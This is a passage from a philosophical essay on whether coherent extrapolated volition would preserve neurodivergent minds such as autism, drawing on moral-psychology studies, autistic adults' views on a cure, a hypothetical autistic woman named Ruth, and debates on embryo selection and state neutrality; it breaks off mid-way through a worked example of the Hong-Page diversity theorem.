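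A commenter on the essay thought that much of Yudkowsky's writing about ethics made sense only if neurodiversity does not affect people's values after ideal reflection, except perhaps in psychopaths. He admitted that Yudkowsky never quite says so. Another commenter read Yudkowsky as making the more modest claim that people build their morality from some basic pieces in similar ways, so everyone ends up within a region that is small compared with the space of all possible goals. A psychopath would not end up wanting paperclips, but the commenter did not expect to like the world a psychopath would choose, and thought he himself might not exist in it.

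The modest reading is easier to believe, but it is too weak to settle much of this question. The difference between wanting autistic people to exist and wanting them not to is tiny compared with the range of all possible goals, but it matters a lot to autistic people.

CEV has some protection against Carlsmith's problem because it does not shape the universe around any one person's values. Another commenter imagined a world in which everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and nobody cares whether others starve. No two of these people share a goal, but all of them could support an AI that feeds everybody. Similarly, autistic and neurotypical people could each want a secure place for minds like their own, and both could support a rule that protects every existing kind of mind. They wouldn't need to agree on what makes a mind valuable, but the rule might not protect kinds of minds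 that don't exist yet.

### How far apart would reflection take people?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues in more detail against expecting agreement. They think it unlikely that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it.

People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these are useful for almost any purpose. One person might think a good life consists of pleasant experience, and another that it consists of getting what you want. Both would cure diseases, since illness is bad on either view. Once the diseases are gone and technology can produce nearly any life, the first might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see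 little point in that.

They also compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whatever directions they choose. After 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, which may be the only reason people agree now. If minority profiles even slightly affect the direction in which people's views start to change, long reflection could magnify the effect.

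Comparing reflection to a random walk could be misleading, because people who wander at random tend to drift apart, while people who reflect may converge. Whether they do depends partly on whether there are moral facts to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if there are. They add that the true morality might then seem alien to most people, who might learn what it was and decline to act on it.

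If there are no such facts, they see a great many "free parameters" that people could set differently. Even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People could also reflect by different rules. They might disagree about whether to give up a strong intuition for the sake of a simple theory, or how far to follow an argument before taking the strangeness of its conclusion as a sign of error. People who began with the same concerns could therefore end up wanting different things because they reason differently.

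Some evidence does suggest convergence. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out the philosopher Michael Smith's replies to sceptics, in which he points to areas of entrenched agreement alongside the entrenched disagreements. Opinion on slavery, democracy and the position of women has also moved a long way in one direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that these changes were good but doubt that they show people converging on the truth. The changes may reflect the needs of industrial economies, or a single wave of liberal ideas when a different set of ideas could have spread instead. Some of the agreement came from pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of hostility from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

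The Mormon case raises a problem for CEV's clause about growing up further together. Growing up together would probably bring people's views closer, but a small group surrounded by a large one may come to agree with it for reasons that have little to do with argument. If the AI models a few autistic people growing up further among a great many neurotypical ones, any agreement it finds about minds might be a product of the social pressure it modelled. The clause does not specify whether such agreement should count.

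Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that groups that suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens and people who never come into existence cannot do this. But autistic people alive today can argue for autism, and in CEV they would have the chance.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, set a much higher standard than CEV needs. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to produce something near the best possible future, which they regard as a narrow target. People who could never agree on the best experience in the universe might still agree that nobody should alter an adult's mind by force, and CEV can act on that agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill also put more hope in trade than in agreement. They imagine that people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible,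 could have the other galaxies that humanity can reach. This is Sarma's suggestion of letting groups live side by side, on a much larger scale.

### Do particular profiles come with particular values?

These arguments are about people in general, but some participants in forum discussions of CEV have made claims about people with particular profiles. One argued that people with Asperger's syndrome, which most clinicians now include under autism, are drawn to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. He thought this explained why so many of them wanted to work on the future of AI. Another contributor described discussing a moral problem with a man who had the diagnosis. In the problem, you and 20 other people are hiding from an army, and one of them is a baby whose crying will give everyone away. Both found it obvious that you should kill the baby if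 nothing else will quiet it, even if the soldiers would have spared the baby and killed only the rest. The man said this was a typically autistic way to think about the problem.

A third contributor had a better explanation: such people are attracted to consistent systems and will ignore an intuition that conflicts with their system. Consequentialism is the obvious system in the modern West, but in the Middle Ages the same people might have worked on theology or natural law, and today some might become strict libertarians. If this is right, the profile affects how firmly someone holds to a principle without determining which principle. After reflection, autistic people might hold the same range of views as everyone else, but with more of them at the extremes.

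Experiments only partly support the idea that autistic people are more consequentialist. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults with high functioning autism* (Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues, 2013) compared how autistic and neurotypical adults responded to moral dilemmas. The autistic group more often chose to harm one person to save several, and reported weaker emotional reactions. But the two groups gave similar ratings of how appropriate the harmful act was.

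Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments in adults with autism*, used highly emotional dilemmas and found no overall difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in willingness to do harm for the greater good, because two opposing influences cancelled out. Participants with stronger autistic traits were less willing, apparently because demanding situations distressed them more. Participants with alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own feelings that is common among autistic people but not confined to them, were more willing. So an apparent effect of autism may come from a trait that only some autistic people have.

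The results are also mixed when money is at stake. In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) offered people a personal gain if they would also benefit a bad cause. Autistic participants were much more likely than the others to refuse. Their refusals are hard to read as coldness. An observer could as easily call them integrity as inflexibility, but choosing between those words involves judging which group weighs personal gain against moral harm correctly.

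Evidence on psychopathy suggests that a person can know what is right without caring about it. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups judged harms that require physical contact to be less permissible than harms at a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers resembled everyone else's. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested how well 109 prisoners could distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that merely break a convention. Their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

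CEV is based on what people want, so a psychopath's correct answers to moral questions offer little reassurance. He might know exactly what morality requires and still not want it, however much more he studied. Psychopaths are the clearest case where a difference in psychological profile might still mean a difference in values after reflection, which is why some people would consider leaving them out of the extrapolation base.

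People with Williams syndrome, by contrast, are a minority whose values the majority might admire. *Absence of racial, but not gender, stereotyping in Williams syndrome children* (Santos, Meyer-Lindenberg and Deruelle, 2010) compared 20 children with the syndrome to typically developing children. Unlike the typically developing children, those with Williams syndrome did not tend to favour their own race, although they held the usual stereotypes about boys and girls. The researchers link this lack of racial bias to the children's lack of fear of strangers. A forum contributor who had read about the syndrome worried that, if a few genes can change someone's warmth this much, more knowledge will not bring people whose minds work differently into agreement. The contributor may be right, but many people who have racial biases wish they did not. If the AI extrapolated them as more like the people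 they wished they were, the majority might change to become more like the children with Williams syndrome, at least in their attitudes to race.

None of these experiments measures what anyone would want after reflection. The participants answered quickly, with the knowledge they had, and mostly about runaway trolleys and similar emergencies. The samples were small. The autistic participants could all follow long written dilemmas, so the results tell us little about autistic people with severe learning disabilities, whose wishes are the hardest to extrapolate. Nobody asked any of the groups which kinds of minds should exist. A more relevant experiment would ask people with different cognitive profiles that question, give them the same facts and arguments, let them discuss it for some weeks, and test whether their answers became more alike. Even this would involve much less reflection than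 coherent extrapolated volition does.

In the existing results, groups with different profiles overlap heavily and often give the same answers, which counts against the idea that each profile has its own morality. But profile may still affect what people want after reflection, because some of the gaps between groups concern how much people feel and care, and learning more facts may not change that.

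In the earlier example, a minority profile needed at least 36 firm supporters among 1,000 people to escape a ban. If 10 of the 1,000 are autistic, and all of them firmly want autism to continue, they are still 26 short. So even if autistic people had distinctive wishes after reflection, those wishes alone would not protect the profile. At least 26 people who are not autistic would also have to come to firmly want autism to continue.

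## Would idealisation keep a neurodivergent person's way of thinking or correct it?

In the example with 1,000 people, the 10 autistic people help to protect autism only if they still want it to continue after the AI has idealised them. Whether they still want this depends on what idealisation does to a mind like theirs.

Ruth is a hypothetical 35-year-old woman who catalogues old maps for a library. She is autistic and has ADHD. She can spend a whole weekend on the history of one stretch of coast and then forget to pay her rent. She flaps her hands when she is pleased. Crowded rooms hurt her ears, and when the noise overwhelms her she sometimes bites her wrist. She often misses the signs that someone wants her to stop talking. Today she would say no to a cure for autism, although after a bad party she has wished she were more like her neurotypical sister.

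The AI could give Ruth more to think with and leave her way of thinking unchanged. Or it could treat her autism as it treats Fred's hatred of Steve, as something that keeps her from seeing what she really wants. It would then count the wish of someone who no longer thought like Ruth.

### What autistic adults say about a cure

Yudkowsky uses "ground zero" for a person's actual decision, before any extrapolation. At ground zero, most autistic adults who answer surveys agree with Ruth. In 2022, an autistic teacher who runs the website Autistic Not Weird published the answers of 7,491 autistic people, about 40% of whom also had ADHD. Fewer than 10% wanted a cure for themselves, and more than 80% did not. Nearly 90% said that other people's attitudes to autism made their lives difficult, while fewer than 60% said that autism itself did.

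The minority who wanted a cure were more likely to have learning disabilities (13%, compared with 7% of all autistic respondents). They were less likely to mention special interests (68% compared with 81%) or creativity (34% compared with 48%). Perhaps people are more likely to want a cure when autism brings them its difficulties but few of its pleasures.

*Deficit difference or both* (Kapp, Gillespie-Lynch and colleagues, 2013) reports an online survey of 657 people, only some of them autistic. Participants who identified as autistic, and those who had heard of neurodiversity, were more likely to see autism as a positive identity that needs no cure.

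People choose whether to answer surveys like these, and many hear about them through online groups that already take a view. The National Autistic Society, a British charity, acknowledged this problem in its own survey, in which 38% of the autistic group had no formal diagnosis and people with little or no speech were under-represented. The most serious omission is people with high support needs, since many of them cannot answer a questionnaire. Autistic Not Weird's founder checked the non-speaking respondents with academic learning difficulties and found almost the same opposition to a cure. He thinks it illogical to assume that people who cannot take the survey would hold the opposite view. That's fair, but it is no safer to assume that they would also oppose a cure, because anyone who can fill in a questionnaire differs from them in a way that may matter a great deal.

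Relatives often speak for them instead, and relatives are more divided. Among non-autistic parents and carers in the same survey, 26% wanted a cure for their relative and 52% opposed one. Amy Lutz, whose son has severe autism, told Spectrum, an autism research news site, that nobody was speaking directly for families like hers. She had helped found an organisation to do so. Julia Bascom, then head of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, objected that the organisation portrayed autistic people as burdens, and said relatives should advocate with autistic people rather than for them.

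Two autistic writers start from similar premises and reach opposite answers about a cure. In *What a Cure Would Destroy*, from Autism Answers Back, an unnamed writer imagines receiving a vaccine that suddenly makes them neurotypical. They would expect to be disoriented to the point of collapse and never recover, because there would be no "me" left. In *I Would Cure My Autism*, Jon agrees that by adulthood nobody can separate the autism from the person, just as you can't get the ingredients back from a baked cake. At 22 he would have refused a cure, but ten years later he sees no reason not to press a button that would make him gradually less autistic.

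The two imagined changes happen at different speeds, which may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who changes over 20 years has time to adjust, and most people change a good deal in that time anyway. But Jon also thinks his autism makes his life worse, while the other writer thinks most of the suffering comes from how people treat autistic people.

### Knowing more and thinking faster

More knowledge looks like the most neutral of the changes. Ruth does not know how she would feel about autism if offices were quiet, strangers said what they meant, and nobody minded her hand movements. Dean (2018), in *Neurodiversity and the Rejection of Cures*, considers a society that accommodates autistic people as well as possible. He finds it easy to imagine that many would be content there and have little wish to change. He also thinks it plausible that many others would still find their condition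 significantly limiting and want a cure.

Jon has tried something like this on a small scale. He left the army for a technology company where he could have any accommodation he needed and his colleagues accepted his manner. The move solved few of his problems. He still offended people without knowing why, struggled to keep friends, and had meltdowns at noisy company events. He admits that this is one person's experience, and the people he met outside work presumably still expected him to read their hints. But it shows that learning more can lead someone to want a cure as well as to reject one. If the AI knew how much of Ruth's trouble would remain in a kinder world, it could reach a different answer for her without changing her way of thinking.

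Thinking faster is also fairly safe for Ruth, because the extra neurons Yudkowsky allows are meant to extend the cognitive processes a person already has. With more neurons, she would presumably notice even more in a map. It is much less clear that this clause would give her a talent for catching hints, which might need a process she doesn't have. The danger is that the designers picture a better brain as a better neurotypical one, and so build her sister's abilities into the idealised Ruth.

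### Can one adviser know both lives?

In Arbital's version, the idealised Ruth knows everything the AI knows. This might include what it is like to be her sister, and that kind of knowledge may not be neutral. Philosophers have raised this problem against ideal advisor theories such as Railton's, in which a fully informed version of you decides what is good for you.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that no single adviser could have all the relevant knowledge, because you can appreciate some lives only by living them, and living one can keep you from appreciating another. His example is an Amish person who has never known what other ways of life offer. An adviser who remembers those other ways cannot experience Amish life as that person does. Sobel doubted that it would help for the adviser to live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover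 all the memories at the end. He thought this because someone who suddenly remembered so many lives might have no settled way to compare them.

Ruth's case has the same structure. To know what a party is like for her sister, she would have to be able to follow one voice among many and get a joke from a raised eyebrow. Someone who does this without effort may remember that parties used to hurt her, but she is no longer someone they hurt.

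In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that what you can appreciate depends on your personality and abilities, so an adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that you lack. She asked why the preferences of somebody so different should settle what is good for you. Sobel worried that the adviser might look at your ordinary life much as you would look at your own life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that you would be better off dead. An idealised Ruth who found conversation easy might think of the real Ruth as damaged.

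Railton's theory contains a partial reply. In his example, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual, dehydrated self to want clear fluids instead. An informed Ruth would likewise have to base her advice on the actual Ruth's love of coastlines and hatred of parties, even if she herself had come to enjoy parties. This protects the actual Ruth's tastes when the question is how she should spend her weekend, but much less when the question is whether she should keep those tastes.

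Another reply is to use more than one adviser. The AI could extrapolate one Ruth who stays autistic and another who has lived for years as a neurotypical person, and let them bargain like the delegates in Bostrom's imaginary parliament. Neither would have to hold both lives in her head. But the designers would have to decide how many votes each Ruth gets, and that choice could decide the result.

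L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why neither Ruth can simply correct the other. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say it is wonderful, but they are judging it as vampires. You can't know what it is like until you try, and trying may change what you care about. Paul concludes that you can't make such a choice in the usual way, by weighing how good each life would be for you, and can only decide whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

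Suppose Ruth, who is neurodivergent, rates her present life 7 out of 10 and expects to rate a neurotypical life 4. After ten years as a neurotypical woman, she would rate that life 8 and her old one 3. Before and after the change, she would choose to stay as she is. Her higher rating afterwards doesn't show that the neurotypical life is better, because she may be using a different scale by then, and because she would rate her life 10 on a drug that made her pleased with everything.

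One answer to Paul is that people often rely on evidence about how others fared, as they do when deciding whether to have children. An AI could make far better predictions and reliably tell Ruth that she would be glad afterwards, but she would still have to decide whether that future gladness is a reason to change.

### Self-control and attention

Arbital's account includes self-control, which the 2004 formula does not mention by name. Yudkowsky admits there that including it raises questions about which parts of a person should control which others. Those questions matter a great deal for ADHD, which makes it hard to pay attention to dull tasks and often comes with intense absorption in interesting ones.

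Ruth plans to fill in her tax form on Monday evening but spends the evening reading about tides. Her best work has come from evenings like that one, and some of her plans really come from other people's expectations. If the designers always treat her plans as what the real Ruth wants and her distraction as a failure, the idealised Ruth loses her ADHD before anyone asks whether she values it.

The unpaid rent is an easier case. She wanted to pay it, she gained nothing she cares about by forgetting, and she would be happy to have that lapse corrected.

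Giving an idealised Ruth the ability to direct her attention at will would change her cognitive profile, even if she used it sparingly and otherwise let her attention wander. Someone who has to decide to be distracted may seldom come across things she wasn't looking for. The idealised Ruth could recognise this and conclude that the real Ruth should have a reminder about the rent and otherwise stay as she is. The AI could then respect the real Ruth's ADHD even though it had removed it from its model of her. But that requires a Ruth without ADHD to see what was good about having it, which is Sobel's problem again.

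### Would the wish to be different survive without stigma?

Ruth's wish to be like her sister could count as a wish to be a better version of herself, like Fred's hope to be free of hatred. But she might only want people to stop laughing at her.

Her refusal of a cure might also change if the stigma disappeared. Dean explains why by comparing two obese girls whose parents offer the same help with diet and exercise. Anita's parents have always been loving and attentive, and she accepts. Brenda's have mostly ignored her except to complain, and she refuses. Dean thinks Brenda is not being unreasonable, because the offer from her parents amounts to one more complaint. Similarly, when a society that has long excluded autistic people looks for a cure, it repeats the message that they are defective. A respondent quoted in *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish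 Autistic Individuals* feared that stigma would grow if people saw autism as a curable disease.

Dean uses this to argue that refusing a cure is a reasonable act of resistance now, whatever autistic people would choose in a fairer society. But CEV is supposed to find out what people would want under better conditions. Ruth's refusal may disappear once there is nothing to protest against if it is mainly a protest, but it should survive if she refuses because she likes how her mind works.

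Ari Ne'eman, who co-founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, offers a way to separate the traits she might want to lose from the ones she only thinks she should lose. In *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"* (2021), he distinguishes traits that are harmful in themselves, such as self-injury, from traits that do no harm except by attracting stigma, such as hand-flapping and avoiding eye contact. He supports treating the harmful traits. Suppressing the stigmatised ones can itself do harm, since studies link autistic adults' efforts to pass as normal with suicidality and other mental health problems. He would therefore leave an autistic trait alone unless changing it is necessary to prevent harm and is the least burdensome way to do so.

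By this test, the AI could idealise away Ruth's wrist-biting but keep her flapping. Ne'eman points out that repetitive actions usually distress people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whereas autistic people generally do them for pleasure or to calm themselves. A clinician sees only behaviour, but an AI with a detailed model of Ruth's mind would know whether she found an action distressing, pleasant or calming.

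Ne'eman accepts that people may have to debate which traits are harmful. Ruth's sensitive hearing is painful, but it may be part of the same kind of sensory intensity that makes the world vivid for the writer at Autism Answers Back. Her trouble with hints is even harder to classify. Jon thinks that missing social signals would be a disadvantage in any society, because the signals are so useful to everyone else. He adds that a wheelchair ramp works without anyone's cooperation, but accommodating him takes patience from everyone he meets. Yet the trait would probably do less harm among people who didn't rely on hints. Whether it harms Ruth therefore depends partly on who else exists, which is one of the things CEV is supposed to determine.

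Somebody might object that Ruth's contentment is not good evidence, because she has merely got used to her situation. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that people apply this idea too freely to disabled people who say they are happy as they are. To know that such a person has settled for something worse, you must already know that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute. Being gay can also make life harder in a prejudiced society, but few of us would now explain away a gay man's contentment as adaptation.

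Barnes limits her argument to physical disability. Some people do lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Jon says he used to repeat to himself that nothing was wrong with being autistic, because he could not bear to believe that his problems would last all his life. But Dean notes that an autistic person who wants a cure might have absorbed the majority's bias in favour of neurotypical people. If the AI discounts contentment as a product of adaptation, it should be equally ready to discount a wish for a cure as a product of shame.

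The AI could test whether Ruth's preference is sour grapes by offering her idealised self a cure that is free, safe and private, in a world where nobody looks down on her. If she still refused, it would be hard to call her preference that. But her refusal would not prove that she had chosen the better life, because she would still have experienced only one of the two.

### Growing up further among the majority

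If 1% of people are autistic, then 99% of the people Ruth grows up further with are not. More than 80% of the autistic people in the Autistic Not Weird survey felt they had to mask, or hide their autistic traits, around non-autistic people, but over half did not feel this around other autistic people. If the AI modelled Ruth living for centuries among mostly non-autistic people, the kind of social pressure that changed the Mormons could change her too.

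Yudkowsky allows the AI to leave out some social influences if our extrapolated selves would judge them not worth including. He mentions the appeal of trashy television, and pressure to mask seems at least as good a candidate. But the majority may not notice this pressure. In the same survey, people with no connection to autism generally did not report trouble understanding autistic people. Damian Milton, who argues that autistic and non-autistic people find each other equally hard to understand, called this an optimistic bias. More knowledge should correct it, provided people learn about the pressure before they have finished growing up together.

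The people someone spends time with can also strengthen their wish to stay autistic. Kapp and colleagues' finding about people who had heard of neurodiversity fits with this, though it doesn't show that the idea changed anyone's mind. If Ruth spent her extra centuries mostly with autistic friends, she might become prouder of her mind and perhaps less willing to hear from someone like Jon, who met angry accusations just for asking about a cure in his surveys. The formula doesn't specify what mix of company would be fair.

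### Two ways to run the calculation

The designers would have to make several choices about Ruth that the formula leaves open. The table gives two sets of choices that fit the formula's wording, and the answers they might produce.

| | Cautious setting | Thorough setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of neurotypical life | Accurate reports from people who live it | Years of living it herself |
| Self-control | Corrects lapses she already regrets | Full control over her attention |
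| Changes to her character | Those she approves of now, once she knows the facts | Also those she would approve of after earlier changes |
| Company | As many autistic people as others | The population as it is |
| Her answer about herself | "Help me with the noise and leave the rest." | "I wouldn't go back to being autistic." |

The cautious setting has some support in Yudkowsky's text. He wants the AI to determine which of a person's desires she would want included before it determines her extrapolated volition. He also says that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are so prone to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. But he expects an AI to go further than a friend could. The thorough setting resembles his example of Fred, in which the AI follows years of psychological growth before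 it discards the plan to kill Steve. If people could change only in ways they would already approve of, the prejudices of Ruth's neighbours might survive too.

The cautious setting seems better for deciding what to do to Ruth. The thorough setting reaches its answer through changes she might have refused, and its result is more distant from her, so by Yudkowsky's rule it gives weaker support for acting. It could still be useful as a warning if it revealed suffering she had stopped noticing.

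The choice could also affect whether autism continues. Ruth might want a cure for herself and still be glad that other people are autistic. But if the thorough setting led all 10 autistic people in the example to want autism gone, firmly and without muddle, the weight against autism would rise from 60 to 70. Preventing a ban would then take 46 firm supporters who are not autistic, up from 26 when the 10 autistic people supported it.

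Even the cautious setting would require enormous changes to some autistic people. Jon describes James, a 22-year-old who speaks in short sentences and needs a great deal of support. When Jon tried to interview him, James asked after about 12 minutes for apples and to watch *WALL-E* instead. To find out what James would think about which minds should exist, the AI would first have to give him the language and abstract thought to understand the question. Yudkowsky's example of a six-month-old infant presents a similar difficulty, and he also mentions people with brain damage.

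The AI could decline to change James that much and count only the wishes he has now. Those wishes would be a reason to keep him safe, with his apples, his film and his brother nearby, but they don't include a view on whether there should be more people like him. His brother Matthew does have a view. He loves James and thinks James has a good life, all things considered, but he would cure him if he could.

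## Would informed people want today's minority profiles to continue?

Matthew would cure James if he could, but we can't infer from that whether he would want nobody like James to be born again. Even if the AI left every living autistic person unchanged, autism could end with them, so informed people would also need a view about future births of autistic people. In the example with 1,000 people, at least 26 who are not autistic would have to firmly want those births.

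### The child with the best life

The philosopher Julian Savulescu gives the best-known argument for avoiding such births, based on his principle of procreative beneficence. In the version that *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children* quotes, people who have decided to have a child and can choose between possible children have "a significant moral reason" to choose the child whose life they can expect to go best, or at least no worse than the others'. The principle does not require anyone to have children, and other reasons can outweigh this one.

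The case against wanting a minority profile to continue is strongest for severe forms of autism. Some autistic people injure themselves, panic at any change of routine, or never learn to speak, and autistic people are more likely than others to have seizures. A more accommodating society might prevent some of the panic but not the seizures.

The principle gives much less guidance about autism in general, because both James and Ruth are autistic and parents can't reliably predict from a genetic test whether a child would be more like one or the other. Suppose one embryo has a 10% chance of becoming an autistic child and another has a 2% chance, and that autism makes a life worse by 5 points out of 100 on average. The second embryo's expected score is then higher by 8% of 5, or 0.4 points. A slightly lower risk of depression in the first could outweigh that difference.

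Some traits also help in one situation and hinder in another. *Great minds think different* (Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) gives the example of latent inhibition, the ability to shut out irrelevant information. People who are bad at this tend to do well on tests of creativity, so parents who want the best for their child can't easily tell whether to choose a strong or weak ability.

A superintelligent AI might remove much of this uncertainty. It could predict that one embryo would probably become a man who never speaks and bites his hands, and that another would probably become a woman who is happiest with old maps. Many informed people might want to prevent the first life and protect the second. CEV would then not treat autism as a single profile. But people could rule out one form of autism after another, as they could with novel profiles, until hardly any were left.

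Some philosophers ask less of parents than Savulescu does. *Affecting future individuals* describes a minimal threshold model, under which parents may have any child except one whose suffering would outweigh everything good in their life. Most autistic people's lives would easily meet this threshold, and Matthew thinks James's does.

Others appeal to what parents owe a child. *Harms to “Others” and the Selection Against Disability View* describes the argument that children have a right to an open future, so parents should not choose an embryo whose condition would close off important choices in adult life. This argument is serious in James's case, because he will probably never live alone or choose a career. It is weaker in Ruth's, because every kind of mind closes off something. Ruth may never enjoy parties, just as her sister may never be happy spending a weekend on the history of one stretch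 of coast.

### A different child

All these arguments face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple has two embryos. One would become Adam, who would be autistic, and the other Beth, who would not. If they choose Beth, Adam never exists, so nobody has missed out on a life. If they choose Adam, he can't complain that he would have been better off as Beth, because his only alternative was not to exist. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* likewise argues that selecting one embryo over another harms neither, except perhaps when the resulting life would be extremely bad.

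This undermines claims on both sides. Someone who opposes autistic births can't usually say that these births harm the children, and someone who wants them to continue can't say that a future without autistic people would wrong the people who were never born. Parfit thought we could still have a reason to prefer the child with the better life, even though choosing the other would be worse for nobody. Procreative beneficence needs a reason of this kind.

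Gene editing may be different. If the couple had only Adam's embryo and edited it, the child might still be Adam, and he could later thank them for the edit or resent them for it. *Affecting future individuals* argues that editing can therefore create a greater obligation towards the child. But if autism is as central to a person as the writer at Autism Answers Back believes, the edited child might not be Adam.

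Living people may care about what kinds of people exist even when no one is wronged, and CEV can act on that concern. The non-identity problem therefore doesn't settle whether informed people would want a minority profile to continue, but it does mean that most of the reasons for continuing it must come from the value of such lives or from their effects on other people.

### Disadvantage, difference and something worth keeping

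Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people are too quick to explain away disabled people's contentment. She holds that disability is a "mere difference", which can make some things harder but does not automatically make someone worse off. If autism is a mere difference, procreative beneficence gives parents no reason to avoid it.

Critics object that if disability were a mere difference, there would be nothing wrong with making a non-disabled person disabled. Barnes replies that it is wrong to change anyone so drastically without consent, whether the change causes or removes a disability. Her reply applies to existing people, but not to the choice between Adam and Beth, which changes nobody. On the mere-difference view, the couple may choose either. Barnes's view would also be hard to extend from physical disability to the forms of autism that involve constant self-injury.

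Even if the view is right about Ruth, it removes a reason against having more people like her without giving a reason in favour. If everyone were indifferent between profiles, autism could disappear because parents found neurotypical children slightly easier to bring up.

In *The Case for Conserving Disability* (2012), the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson argues that disability is a source of stories, knowledge and ethical understanding that a society would lose by eliminating it. As Hughes notes, she recognises that some of this knowledge depends on suffering. That makes her argument awkward for anyone choosing which child to have, because it seems wrong to want somebody to suffer so that others can learn. Her argument is more persuasive for people whose lives are good but unusual.

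Records of how autistic people thought would not fully replace having autistic people, even if an AI that knew everything about autism stored them in detail and let anyone consult them. A record of how Ruth saw the world in her own time would not contain what someone like her would notice about a world 300 years later.

Hughes also quotes a comparison between neurological variety and the variety of human languages. People often regret the death of a language even when the last speakers' grandchildren are content to speak another. They seldom think that parents must bring up children in a dying language, but they may want it taught and its speakers left in peace. If informed people felt the same way about autism, they would want it to continue, though perhaps not strongly enough to give anything up for it.

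### Fairness to people who are already alive

Selection can also affect autistic people who already exist. The "expressivist" objection is that choosing embryos without a disability expresses the view that people who have it should not have been born. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* replies that pregnant women take folic acid to prevent neural tube defects, and nobody thinks this insults people who have them. The analogy is imperfect because selection replaces one possible child with another, while folic acid protects a particular child.

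Some autistic people do feel the insult. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, one respondent feared that aborting autistic fetuses would lead people to see living autistic adults as failed abortions. More knowledge might correct that attitude in the majority, and autistic people would then have less to fear. The insult is therefore a stronger reason against selection today than it would be among people who had learned to respect autistic adults.

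Becoming rarer would hurt people with minority profiles, whatever anyone's attitude toward them. If autistic people fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a town of 50,000 would have 5 instead of 500. Those 5 would find few friends who thought as they did, and schools and employers would have less reason to adapt. Parents often want a second child partly for the sake of the first, and this doesn't wrong the second, so wanting children to be born as company for others is less odd than it may seem.

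Political philosophy provides another argument from fairness. Many philosophers believe that a state should be neutral between religions, languages and sexual orientations because it owes its citizens equal respect. The same reasoning can apply to neurological differences. Fluorescent lights in public offices make some autistic people ill, and some typefaces slow down dyslexic readers. A state could avoid both at little or no extra cost.

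One objection is that the state should be neutral only between ideas of a good life, and that autism is a disability rather than such an idea. But many autistic people value autism as part of how they want to live. Accommodation shouldn't depend on this anyway, since public buildings should have ramps whether or not wheelchair users value being unable to walk.

Another objection is that neutrality would have to cover psychopathy too, and so might forbid long prison sentences because they fall heavily on psychopaths. A defender can answer that neutrality is one value among several and may be outweighed when a group endangers others. This answer would let CEV treat autism and psychopathy differently without claiming that one is more natural than the other.

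What neutrality requires is less clear when the question is who will be born. A state that is neutral between religions need not guarantee each of them believers in the next generation, but it shouldn't pay people to leave one. By analogy, CEV should not ban autistic births, or help parents avoid having an autistic child while refusing to help those who want one. These rules would permit autistic births, but would not by themselves ensure that autism continues. Neutrality would help more by changing what parents expect. A couple might worry less about having an autistic child if schools were quiet and employers were patient.

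### Does a society need different kinds of minds?

People who don't value autism for its own sake might still want it to continue because it is useful. Tony Langdon made this argument on the Independent Living list, and it now has a mathematical version. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team chosen at random from a diverse population of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals.

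Their theorem concerns a problem with a finite number of possible answers, one of which is best. Each solver starts from some answer and either improves it or leaves it alone. The theorem assumes that every solver, working alone, sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best answer, and that wherever one gets stuck, some other solver can make progress. It also assumes that one solver does better on average than any other, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one.

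Suppose there are four answers, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, and two solvers, Ada and Ben. When they work together, each takes over where the other stops.

| Starting answer | Ada reaches | Ben reaches | Ada and Ben reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 37.5 | 27.5 | 40 |

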